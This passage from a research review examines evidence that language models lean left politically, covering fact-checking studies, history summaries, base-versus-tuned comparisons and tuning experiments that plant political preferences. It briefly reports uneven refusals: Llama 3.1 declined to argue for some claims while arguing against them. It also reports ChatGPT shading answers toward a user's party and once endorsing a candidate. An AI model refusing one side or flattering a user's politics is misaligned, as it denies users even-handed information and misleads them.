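The 13 commercial models were right 72.5% of the time when the result suited the interventionist side and 64.1% when it suited the free-market side. For the seven open models, the figures were 66.1% and 51.9%. If we treat the interventionist side as the left, which is reasonable for economics but not for politics in general, the error asymmetries are about +8 and +14 points. Seventeen of the 20 models had a gap in this direction. The gap was largest in healthcare, at about 20 points, and almost absent in trade.

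The pro-market questions might have been harder, so the researchers paired questions of similar difficulty on similar subjects. The average gap fell only from 10.5 points to 9.5. However, they used another model, GPT-5-mini, to rate the difficulty, and it may underestimate how hard the same questions are.

A bigger problem is that 57.7% of the 878 results suited the interventionists. Suppose a model knew nothing about the individual studies but had picked up that proportion from the literature and guessed the interventionist answer 57.7% of the time. It would be right on 57.7% of the results that suited the interventionists and 42.3% of the rest, a gap of about 15 points without any political preference. The real models came close to this proportion, with interventionist answers making up 59.5% of those that matched either side's expectation.

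The direction of the mistakes is a fairer test, because the imaginary guesser would make equal numbers of pro-government and pro-market mistakes. For every 100 mistakes, pro-government ones outnumbered pro-market ones by an average of 2.3 in the commercial models and 7.3 in the open models. So some lean seems to remain after allowing for sensible guessing, though it is slight in the commercial models.

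The left lean isn't universal either. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate when the result favored the free-market side, and the newest models had generally moved in that direction. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that published findings may not represent the true effects, since economists choose what to study and journals choose what to print. A model that had learned the literature perfectly would therefore reproduce any bias in it.

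### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers have judged thousands of claims by politicians, but their verdicts are hard to use as an answer key for measuring political lean in models' answers.

Between February and September 2025, users of the social network X asked two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, to check posts nearly 1.7 million times. According to *@Grok Is This True?*, which analyses these requests, both chatbots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. This included Grok, the usual exception to the left lean.

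But even an accurate fact-checker will reject more posts by Republicans if Republicans on X post more falsehoods. Some independent evidence suggests that they do, at least among politicians. *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) found that 3.87% of the links that Republican members of Congress shared on Twitter led to untrustworthy websites, compared with 0.42% for Democrats. The trust ratings came from the company NewsGuard and could also be disputed, but a second, independently compiled list showed a similar difference.

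To find a lean, we would need to know how often the chatbots wrongly rejected true posts from each side, and human verdicts are only a rough guide to that. On a sample of 100 posts, human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, while Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. With that much disagreement, a modest lean could easily go unnoticed.

*A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (2023), an early study, compared ChatGPT's ratings with journalists' separately by party and found ChatGPT more generous to both parties. It raised the credibility of the Democratic politicians in the case studies by 38–41% and of the Republicans by 24–47%. These ranges overlap, so there is no clear sign of a lean. Fact-checkers also choose which claims to check, and *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) reports asymmetries in how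 American organizations select false statements about politicians. A collection of their verdicts can therefore create a false appearance of a lean or hide a real one, just as a badly chosen quiz can.

One result from German politics doesn't fit a simple left lean. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested a GPT model on questions with falsehoods about political parties embedded in them. The model rejected falsehoods about the far-right AfD more firmly than those about other parties, even when it had little knowledge of the subject. None of its false beliefs were about the AfD or the centre-right CDU/CSU.

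The clearest lean in the fact-checking studies is in which sources the models cite. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 models on 18 years of claims judged by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that nearly 99% of the sources the models cited were credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but the mix leaned left. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found a similar preference in three smaller models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Answers based on credible left-leaning sources can be accurate, but the choice of sources may affect which facts the answers include.

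Refusals can make the evidence one-sided too. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), researchers asked Meta's Llama 3.1 to write one passage supporting a claim and another criticizing it, for use in a fact-check. For some claims, the model refused to write the supporting passage but wrote the critical one, so a fact-check based on its output would start with only the case against the claim. The claims it refused to support included some about Donald Trump and Covid-19.

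### Accurate answers with a slant

The best evidence on selection and emphasis comes from an experiment on history. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia's account, and others read one by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

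GPT-4o wrote three versions, all factually accurate. For the default version, the researchers told it only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions to adopt. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their views from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

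| Summary | Readers' average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

The default summary moved readers about half as far from Wikipedia's position as the deliberately liberal one did. The shift was only a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The default summary had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when the researchers analyzed each group separately. Daniel Karell, the senior author, calls the effects modest in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, but adds that they could compound for people who often use chatbots to look up facts.

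The experiment compares GPT-4o's default summaries with Wikipedia, which may have its own slant. If Wikipedia leans left, the summaries lean further left than the experiment suggests, and if it leans right, they may be closer to neutral. Both events were also protests for causes that the left tends to support. Shu and colleagues partly address this limitation by showing that GPT-4o usually framed other events liberally too, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody has repeated this experiment with a current model.

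A more recent study examined the answers real users get. Just before the November 2026 midterms, Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) gives the preliminary results. Each participant's account sent ChatGPT the same questions twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Some questions asked for voting advice, and others were largely factual, such as how tariffs had affected the country. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

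With memory on, answers moved very slightly towards the user's own party, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Their tone and sources did not differ much, so the researchers think the change came from what ChatGPT emphasized. Only 2 of 576 answers to the voting-advice questions contained an open endorsement. One of these was for a user who was a Michigan Democrat and cared most about protecting democracy. The judges rated the answer 0 with memory off. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the rating fell to −3.

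The Algorithms+Elections Project compared each user's ChatGPT answers with and without memory and found that emphasis can vary with the user in both directions. A fixed lean from training can't explain this variation, which is a milder form of what Törnberg and Schimmel saw when they told models the asker's party. Because the project compared answers given to the same user, its result doesn't show whether ChatGPT leans left overall.

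Uneven confidence has had the least study. Phan and colleagues included it in a test of how evenly models treat matched subjects, such as gun control and gun rights. GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity when asked, but it refused to make "a blanket attack" on Islam and offered a short, heavily qualified critique instead. On a scale where 100% means no bias in tone or framing, GPT-5.5 scored 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.3 only 25.2%. These scores combine many kinds of unevenness and don't show which side benefits. The prompts asked the models to argue for or against something, so a model might treat the two sides more evenly when asked a factual question.

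### How strong is the case?

The evidence for a left lean is much weaker for facts than for opinions. In the two most direct tests of outright errors, most models leaned left, but the effect was fragile in one test and slight among commercial models in the other. A lean in which facts models select and emphasize is more plausible, given their historical summaries and choice of sources, though this evidence comes mostly from older models. If post-training does cause a lean in factual answers, that lean is probably smaller than the opinion scores suggest and lies more in emphasis than in false statements.

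## Is the lean already there before post-training?

The evidence so far comes from finished chatbots, whose answers can't be used to tell which stage of training produced a lean. The most direct test is to compare a chatbot with the base model it was trained from. Both learned from the same pre-training text, so any difference between their answers must come from post-training.

Base models are hard to test for a lean because they continue text instead of answering questions. Given a survey question, a base model may write another survey question. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) asked several models to respond with "yes" or "no". In the base models, usually neither word was among the ten most likely next words. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), cited in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*,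 concluded that surveys can't measure the bias of base models because the answers changed too much with the wording of the prompt.

### Early attempts

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, avoided this problem by measuring probabilities instead of reading answers. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and recorded how likely each model was to produce "A", "B", "C" or "D" next. They rescaled those probabilities to add up to 100% and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

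The match score depends on how far the model's answers are from the group's. On a question with four ordered options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", the largest possible distance is three steps. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" and the model puts all its probability one step away, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If the model puts all its probability on "not at all", the score is 0. The table gives the average score over all the questions for seven of the nine models.

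| Model | Stage | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | Base | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.798 |
| text-ada-001 | Tuned | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| davinci | Base | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| text-davinci-001 | Tuned | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 |
| text-davinci-003 | Tuned | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| j1-grande | Base | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Tuned | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 |

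All four base models in the study matched moderates best, and three of them matched conservatives slightly better than liberals. Most of the tuned models were further left, and text-davinci-003 matched liberals best. This is the clearest early evidence that post-training adds a left lean.

But a much larger change was that text-davinci-003 matched every group, including liberals, less closely than davinci did. It tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer. For example, it put more than 99% on approving of Joe Biden. A base model that spreads its probability more evenly will resemble a group whose members disagree, so the base models may have looked moderate because they didn't strongly favor any answer. The rescaling makes this harder to detect, since a model that gave the four letters only 2% of its probability would be rescaled the same way as one that gave them 98%. Santurkar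 and colleagues also couldn't rule out some tuning in j1-grande, one of their "base" models, because the companies had disclosed so little.

Rozado gave the questionnaires to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. The models scored close to the centre, but so did a program that picked answers at random. GPT-3.5 matched the replies to the tests' permitted answers. When Rozado checked a sample by hand, he agreed with its matches 93% of the time for chatbots but only 56% for base models.

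A test-taker can also score near the centre either by holding moderate views or by giving left and right answers that cancel out. Rozado thinks the base models' answers cancelled out, and he called the results suggestive but inconclusive. Mowshowitz's claim that most models are near the centre after pre-training needs better evidence than these results.

### What the training text contains

Ceron and colleagues measured political lean in random samples of the training data for Olmo 2, whose makers published the data for every stage, and for two other open models, Falcon 2 and Pythia. To check that the samples were large enough, they took two from the main Olmo 2 dataset, one twice the size of the other. The smaller sample was 4.1% left-leaning and 1.5% right-leaning, and the larger was 4.3% left-leaning and 1.6% right-leaning.

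Leaving out the neutral documents makes the stages easier to compare.

| Olmo 2 training data | Left-leaning documents in sample | Right-leaning documents in sample | Left share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training set | 12,790 | 4,644 | 73% |
| Later, more selective pre-training set | 10,537 | 3,374 | 76% |
| SFT examples | 2,863 | 242 | 92% |
| Preference data | 5,792 | 920 | 86% |

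The classifier was a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. It correctly classified 75% of 4,434 news articles that human experts had rated. It labeled 5.6% of the right-leaning articles left-leaning, but only 1.4% of the left-leaning articles right-leaning. It labeled 14.1% of the neutral articles left-leaning and 5.5% right-leaning.

The classifier's mistakes on neutral articles matter most, because nearly all the training text is neutral. It labeled 14.1% of neutral articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning. At those rates, if a collection contained only neutral documents, 72% of the ones labeled political would be labeled left-leaning, which is close to the 73% in the main pre-training set. The classifier must make fewer such mistakes on ordinary web pages than on news, since it labeled only about 6% of that set political. But if its mistakes there favor the left in a similar ratio,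 the 73% could largely be an error.

Ceron and colleagues also ran a check without the classifier, counting documents from news outlets whose leaning they already knew. They gave extra weight to right-leaning outlets because their list had fewer of them. By that count, left-leaning outlets supplied 59% of the partisan news documents in the main set and 65% in the more selective one. So the pre-training text probably leans left, though perhaps less than the classifier's figures suggest. The classifier's known errors are also too small to easily explain the 92% for SFT data.

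These figures are consistent with both stages contributing. Pre-training supplies far more political text, since its main set is 22.4 terabytes and the SFT set is 1.41 gigabytes. Post-training data is more one-sided, comes last, and has the same question-and-answer form as a chat. A modest amount of text can matter at that stage, as Rozado's cheap retraining of GPT-3.5 suggests. The preference data is harder to interpret because each comparison contains one answer to imitate and one to avoid, and a count of left-leaning text doesn't show which kind of answer the text came from.

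### The same model before and after

Ceron and colleagues then tested the models on 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in six forms, including a negated one and one with the opposite meaning, combined each form with 12 different instructions, and collected 30 answers to each combination. The resulting 2,160 answers per statement are enough to detect a weak tendency in a very noisy model.

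They calculated a model's stance on a statement as (A − D)/(A + D), where A is the number of times it agreed and D the number of times it disagreed. A model that agreed 1,500 times and disagreed 500 times would score (1,500 − 500)/2,000, or +0.5. A model that always agreed would score +1, and one that agreed and disagreed equally often would score 0. The formula excludes answers that were neither. They then combined the statements into eight policy areas, giving more weight to statements on which the model was consistent.

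The base models' stances were weak but mostly leaned left. They favoured a larger welfare state, environmental protection and a liberal society, and opposed free-market economic policy. Pythia was the exception on migration, where it slightly favoured restrictions. After SFT and preference training, Olmo 2 held much the same positions more strongly. It had no clear position on law and order at any stage.

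To compare the models with their data, the researchers had a language model judge whether the left- and right-leaning documents supported or opposed each policy. Across the eight policy areas, the documents' stances correlated with the models' at 0.87 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. For Olmo 2, the correlation was 0.88 between the base model and the main pre-training set, and 0.93 after each of the two tuning steps.

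This number is less informative than it looks, because each correlation rests on only eight points, and the one for Pythia, 0.63, was not statistically significant. The training sets are also very similar, with correlations of 0.97 or higher between the pre-training sets, so a model's stances would correlate with almost any of them, including sets it had never seen. A high correlation therefore can't show which stage a stance came from, and Ceron and colleagues accept that it doesn't establish a cause.

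The policy areas where the stages differ are more useful. The table gives the share of partisan documents that supported and opposed each policy.

| Policy | Main pre-training set | SFT examples | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger welfare state | 32% for, 4% against | 37% for, 1% against | 43% for, 2% against |
| Restrictions on migration | 3% for, 7% against | 1% for, 6% against | 2% for, 6% against |
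| Free-market economic policy | 5% for, 13% against | 3% for, 3% against | 6% for, 6% against |

On economic policy, the pre-training text leaned clearly against free markets, while the post-training data was evenly balanced. Olmo 2 still opposed free-market policy after tuning, which suggests that it inherited the position from pre-training rather than from the content of the tuning data. On migration, the SFT examples were more lopsided than the pre-training text, so tuning could have added to the lean.

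Foreign policy fits neither pattern, since the base models favoured an open foreign policy although the pre-training documents didn't. Ceron and colleagues think this is because the test statements were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were about topics such as the war in Ukraine and US trade. The same mismatch in topics could affect the other areas, where it would be harder to notice. The judging was also rough, with an average accuracy score of 65%, and two human annotators agreed only moderately.

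### Many voices before tuning, one after

Olmo 2's answers suggest that tuning strengthened an existing lean. Tam's study of Llama 3.1 8B, published in June 2026, suggests almost the opposite. Tam gave the base and tuned versions 84 unfinished sentences, some about contested issues, others about history or science, and a few about everyday matters such as how to cook a steak.

The base model wrote in whatever partisan voice the prompt suggested. It continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" as the conservative think tank might, with free enterprise and traditional American values. It continued "The ACLU fights for" on behalf of the civil liberties group, using "we". It described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model described both organizations from the outside and described abortion as "a complex and sensitive topic" before listing arguments on both sides.

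Tam also measured the change inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. In an earlier study, a program learned to tell Republican from Democratic members of Congress using the numbers the tuned Llama produced for 190,491 of their tweets. This gives a scale, with positive scores for text that resembles the Republicans' tweets. On the 84 prompts, the base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.235. The tuned model's scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

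Because the scale came from the tuned model, it may not measure partisanship properly in the base model. Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as political positions and uses them only to compare the spread. The tuned model's scores are also easy to misread, since they averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although the answers were balanced. Tam traced about two-thirds of that offset to the tweets used to build the measuring tool. Most of the part that came from the model's own features was due to a feature for formal, numbered lists. Republicans far outnumbered Democrats in the tweets that activated this feature most, but those tweets had a format in common rather than a policy.

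Tam got stronger evidence by shifting both models' internal numbers in a direction associated with attacks on Joe Biden, then asking them to continue a sentence about federal diversity programmes. The base model called the programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described what they were designed to do. Tam concludes that tuning left the model's partisan knowledge in place but disconnected it from what the model writes.

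On this evidence, post-training made Llama's open-ended writing more neutral, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies tune models to the left. Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from forced-choice tests. A model that has learned to present both sides can't do so when it can only agree or disagree, and the answers it gives instead may happen to match the left's.

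That can't be the whole explanation, because readers and judges also found a left lean in chatbots' open-ended answers. An answer that lists both sides can still favour one, as GPT-5.5's did in the rerun of the Washington Post's test. Llama 3.1 8B is also a single small model from 2024, and the companies behind the leading chatbots tune their models differently.

### Predictability instead of opinions

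Another way to avoid questionnaires is to measure how well a model predicts what politicians have said. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* does this for five base models and their tuned versions, using party manifestos, national parliamentary debates and proceedings of the European Parliament in 37 languages.

The measure is perplexity, which is lower when a text is easier for the model to predict. If a text has L tokens and the model gives the whole text a probability P, its perplexity is 2 to the power of −(1/L) × log₂ P. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The test works on base models as well as chatbots, because the model doesn't have to answer anything.

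The researchers ranked five party families in each of ten languages by how well a model predicted their manifestos. The best-predicted family got 4 points and the worst-predicted got none, so a model that favoured no family would average 2 for each. These are the averages for the largest model they tested.

| Llama 3.1 70B | Socialist and other left | Social democrats | Liberals | Conservatives | Nationalists |
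|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Tuned | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

In the European Parliament data, tuning hardly changed the order of the parties by perplexity. The base and tuned versions' perplexities for each party had a correlation of 0.99 for the Llama and Qwen models and 0.97 for Google's Gemma. The researchers conclude that the unequal treatment of parties comes from pre-training and that tuning barely affects it.

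However, the models seem to favour large, established parties over small or radical ones, rather than simply leaning left. This may be because more of the training text resembles what established parties write. In the European Parliament, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B predicted the main centre-right group (17.8) about as well as the main centre-left group (17.7). It predicted the Greens less well (21.0) and members outside any group worst (21.7).

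A model can also predict a party's speeches well without favoring the party's positions. Tuning could change a chatbot's position on every issue without changing how well it predicts a manifesto, so the 0.99 is weak evidence about the lean in a chatbot's answers. It does show that the base models were more familiar with some parties than others.

### Letting the base model see some answers

Haller and colleagues found a way to get usable answers from base models. They showed a model 60 political questions with the yes-or-no answers of one member of the Swiss parliament, then asked it to predict that member's answer to one more. After 60 examples, even a base model usually continues with "yes" or "no". They repeated this for up to 192 members and subtracted the share who had said yes from the model's average prediction. If 50% said yes and the model predicted 60%, its bias would be +10 points.

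They did this for seven statements about values. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percentage points. The margins of error are large enough that the last two changes may be noise.

| Statement | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| It is best for a child if one parent stays home | +21.0 | −26.5 |
| Digitalization brings more opportunities than risks | −23.5 | +0.9 |
| Punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them | −2.9 | −18.8 |
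| The innocent have nothing to fear from state security | +8.2 | 0.0 |
| A statement on the environment | +4.5 | +10.8 |
| A statement on the free market | +0.6 | +4.2 |
| A statement on redistribution | +3.4 | +4.9 |

The result for parents flipped in both the 70B model and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Agreeing with the statements on parents, punishment and state security is usually a conservative answer. Tuning reduced predicted agreement with all three in the 70B model, which looks like a move towards social liberalism. In the 8B model, however, tuning raised predicted agreement on state security from 12.3 to 31.5 points too high. Haller and colleagues found no general liberal or conservative lean in the Llama models, before or after tuning. They found a mostly liberal lean in GPT-3.5, but had no base version of it for comparison.

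Even the flip is ambiguous. About 30% of the politicians agreed that a parent should stay home. The 70B base model's average prediction was about 51%, and the tuned model's was about 3%. The base model's 51% may only reflect uncertainty, and on a question where most people say no, an uncertain model will appear to favour yes. The tuned model was exactly as accurate as guessing "no" for everyone. So tuning may have replaced uncertainty with a confident answer that happened to be liberal.

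The test also measures how well a model imitates someone else, which differs from how it would answer when not imitating anyone. It doesn't work for every base model either, since an early Olmo model answered "no" to every question.

### Changing the encyclopedia

The best test of inheritance would be to train a large model from scratch on different political text, but that would be very expensive. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper substitute in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They took 52,304 political articles that exist on both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. They then trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3 on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions, with the same settings.

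They then had simulated users argue with each model for five turns about the 62 statements of the Political Compass. Left-wing and right-wing users defended the same positions for different reasons. For example, both might oppose a tax rise, the left-wing user because it burdens workers and the right-wing user because it extends the state's power. The researchers counted how often the model ended up accepting the user's argument. The table gives the left-wing users' advantage in percentage points.

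| Model | Before the extra training | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

After training on Grokipedia, neither model had a gap distinguishable from zero. The articles contained no chat examples or ratings of answers, so plain text can change how a model responds to political arguments, as the inheritance explanation requires.

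But the experiment doesn't show that Qwen's original lean came from its pre-training text. Elbouanani and colleagues call the starting models "base", but these models could already hold conversations, as they did in the rest of the study, and they were trained on the encyclopedia text last. The smaller model was trained on only about 165 million tokens of it, compared with the trillions used in modern pre-training. If so little text can remove a lean when it comes last, a small amount of tuning data could plausibly create one. Grokipedia is also written by a chatbot, so a model trained on it may pick up that chatbot's slant, as Rozado suspects happened with text from ChatGPT. Accepting a user's argument is also a different behaviour from answering a factual question.

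### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement makes sense if a base model has no single position on an issue, only a range of likely continuations. A model might support a higher minimum wage in 60 of 100 attempts and oppose it in 40. Its stance would be +0.2 by the formula Ceron and colleagues used, a weak lean that thousands of answers would reveal. Its answers to a short questionnaire would look almost random, as those of Rozado's base models did. If it were given a partisan-sounding sentence, it would firmly favor that side, as Tam's did.

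Now suppose post-training teaches the model to answer consistently, and it settles on its more common answer. Its stance rises from +0.2 to +1, so the measured lean is five times as large, although nothing in the tuning was about politics.

On most issues, a push to the left, whether deliberate or accidental, would look the same as tuning that only makes the model's answers more consistent. But where the base model leans right, tuning for consistency alone should move it further right, while a push to the left should move it towards the centre or past it.

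There is some evidence that tuning preserves the direction of a model's existing positions and some that it pushes them left, but neither case is decisive. Olmo 2 kept the direction of its positions through tuning, but its base version already leaned left on most issues, so there were few positions that a push to the left could have reversed. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were liberal overall but still gave conservative answers on religion, which a general push to the left doesn't easily explain. However, Llama's two base versions were evenly split on whether a parent should stay home, or slightly in favour by the 70B model's average, and tuning turned both firmly against it.

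The models also differ in ways that no method can correct. Santurkar and Rozado tested base models from the GPT-3 era, which had probably been trained on little chat-style text. Olmo 2's base training included FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers, so its "base" version had already received a little of what post-training provides. That may be one reason its positions were easier to detect.

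The evidence best supports the view that some of the lean arises before post-training. The base version of Olmo 2, the model with the most open data, already leaned left, and its lean on economic policy remained after tuning on evenly balanced data. How much post-training adds is much less certain, because it might add a lean but also makes an existing one measurable.

These studies all concern opinions, imitation or writing style. None checked whether base models make more left-leaning than right-leaning factual mistakes, which is the comparison that matters most for factual answers. Haller and colleagues' approach could be adapted to do this. Researchers could show a base model a few dozen neutral factual questions with correct answers, then ask a disputed one, and count the mistakes in each direction before and after tuning.

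## Can tuning produce a lean this broad?

Comparing base models with finished chatbots leaves it unclear how much of the lean post-training adds. Some researchers instead tune a model themselves, on data they have chosen, and measure what changes. Their experiments help show whether a lean trained on a few political questions spreads to others. If it does, a broad lean could arise without anyone tuning countless answers the same way.

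### Three versions of GPT-3.5

The best-known demonstration is Rozado's cheap retraining of GPT-3.5, though that model is long out of date. He trained a left-wing version, a right-wing version, and a third meant to be moderate.

| Version | Sources included | Snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
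| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | A think tank that tries to combine left and right views, and a book by Steve McIntosh | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

These are tiny amounts of text. Pre-training for Olmo 3 used nearly 900,000 times as many tokens as RightWingGPT's tuning did.

Rozado uses charts rather than numbers to show how far the models moved. The two partisan versions moved in the intended directions on the four tests he charted, and DepolarizingGPT ended up nearer the centre. He reports similar results on the other seven tests.

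Tuning is therefore strong enough to produce a lean. But the training data included model-written answers to political questions, presumably on many of the same subjects as the tests. A model trained to give conservative answers about taxes needs to generalise very little to do the same on a test question about taxes.

### Changing the mixture

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested directly whether tuning on some political questions shifts a model's answers to others. They started with the Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and kept 200 on which the most common answers among Democrats and Republicans fell on opposite sides of the scale. They held 100 of these out of training and reworded each of the other 100 in 25 ways, which gave 2,500 training examples.

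They then made eleven versions of the training set, raising the share of examples that gave the Democrats' answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The remaining examples gave the Republicans' answer. Every version used the same questions, so any difference between the resulting models had to come from the mixture of answers.

They tuned three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Olmo 2 7B) on these sets. They trained each model along five paths: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model drafts several answers to a question, eight in this case, and training favours the drafts that score above the group's average. A draft scored well if it chose the answer that the mixture called for. In paths with several stages, the earlier stages used an even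 mixture, so only the last one pushed the model to one side.

The agreement score is D/(D + R), where D is the number of questions on which a tuned model gives the Democrats' answer and R is the number on which it gives the Republicans'. A score of 0.5 is an even split. The amplification score measures whether the model leans further than its training data did. When most of the training examples are Democratic, it is the agreement score minus the Democratic share of the examples. When most are Republican, it is the Democratic share minus the agreement score, so a positive score always means the model exaggerates the lean in its data.

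Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the examples give the Democrats' answer. On the 100 trained questions, the model gives the Democrats' answer 84 times, the Republicans' 14 times and some other answer twice. Its agreement score is 84/98, or 0.86, and its amplification score is 0.86 − 0.70, or +16 points. On the 100 untrained questions, it gives the Democrats' answer 51 times and the Republicans' 34 times. The agreement score there is 51/85, or 0.60, and the amplification score is −10 points. Despite the negative score, the model still leans toward the Democrats on the untrained questions, giving their answer in 60% of the cases where it gives either party's.

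The table shows the real amplification scores for the party questions, averaged across the three models and the uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%. The highest possible average is 25 points, because a 90% Democratic mixture, for example, leaves room for only 10.

| Training path | Trained questions | Untrained questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.1 | −0.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17.1 | −1.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.8 | −3.8 |
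| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +3.4 | −6.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +14.3 | −4.7 |

On the trained questions, every path exaggerated the imbalance, partly because the score counts only the model's most likely answer. A model that gives the Democrats' answer a 70% probability on every question is scored as giving that answer every time. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, the exaggeration shrank but did not disappear.

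Adding five general-knowledge questions for every political example reduced the effect only slightly. Political examples make up a much smaller share of real tuning data, but the result suggests that they needn't be a large share to determine a model's political answers.

The untrained questions matter more here. Answers to them also moved toward the mixture, though less than answers to the trained questions. A model that copied every mixture exactly would average 27 points from an even split. On the party questions, the tuned models averaged 35.5 points from an even split on trained questions and 21 on untrained ones. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that divide Americans by education, the figures were 34 and 11. How far a preference spreads therefore seems to depend on the subject. Perhaps someone's party reveals more about their other opinions than whether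 they went to college, so the model had a stronger pattern to learn.

The numbering of the answer options is a serious problem for a political reading of these results, though. Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options on the trained questions without changing the wording. In most cases, the effect of the mixture reversed too, so that models trained on mostly Democratic answers now leaned toward Republican ones. The models had apparently learned to prefer certain option numbers. On an untrained question, a habit of picking high numbers looks like a political lean if one group's answers tend to come late in the list. In the trained religion questions, one group's answer had the higher number 67% of the time. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the spread was opinion and how much was numbering.

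When the models reasoned before answering, the exaggeration largely went away, though the preference remained. The SFT and DPO examples for this version included a short chain of reasoning, and the models wrote their own before choosing an option. Their agreement scores then roughly matched the mixture on trained questions, and their scores on untrained questions moved less than before. Many current chatbots reason before they answer, so the scores in the table may overstate the effect the same data would have on them.

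### A lean that neutral training leaves in place

Liu and colleagues also checked whether later tuning could undo a preference. They used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, from one that sided with the Republicans on every trained question to one that almost always sided with the Democrats. A second round of SFT on a nearly balanced mixture brought each of them back to an even split.

With DPO, balanced preference data left the models close to where they had started. The fully Republican version stayed Republican even when 60% of the comparisons favoured the Democrats' answer, and became roughly neutral only at 70%. GRPO had even less effect on this version, which stayed Republican at every mixture, including one that rewarded only the Democrats' answers. This is probably because a model with a very firm preference drafts the same answer eight times, so all eight drafts get similar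 scores, which leaves little difference for the training to reinforce.

This means a company could run perfectly even-handed preference training and still release a model that leans, because that training failed to remove a lean from an earlier stage. However, Liu and colleagues instilled the preferences with SFT, and a preference inherited from pre-training may be easier or harder to shift.

The planted preferences also resisted prompting. Liu and colleagues added a sentence that attributed the opposite answer to most people or to researchers, or simply mentioned that answer. In models whose first round of SFT had given them a clear preference that later training preserved, this flipped only 1–9% of the answers, depending on the model. But Törnberg and Schimmel could reverse the lean of commercial chatbots with one sentence about the user. The lean in real chatbots may be shallower than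 any preference in this experiment. Or Liu and colleagues' models may simply have ignored the extra sentence because they had learned to do little besides choose a number.

### Preferences passed on through unrelated tasks

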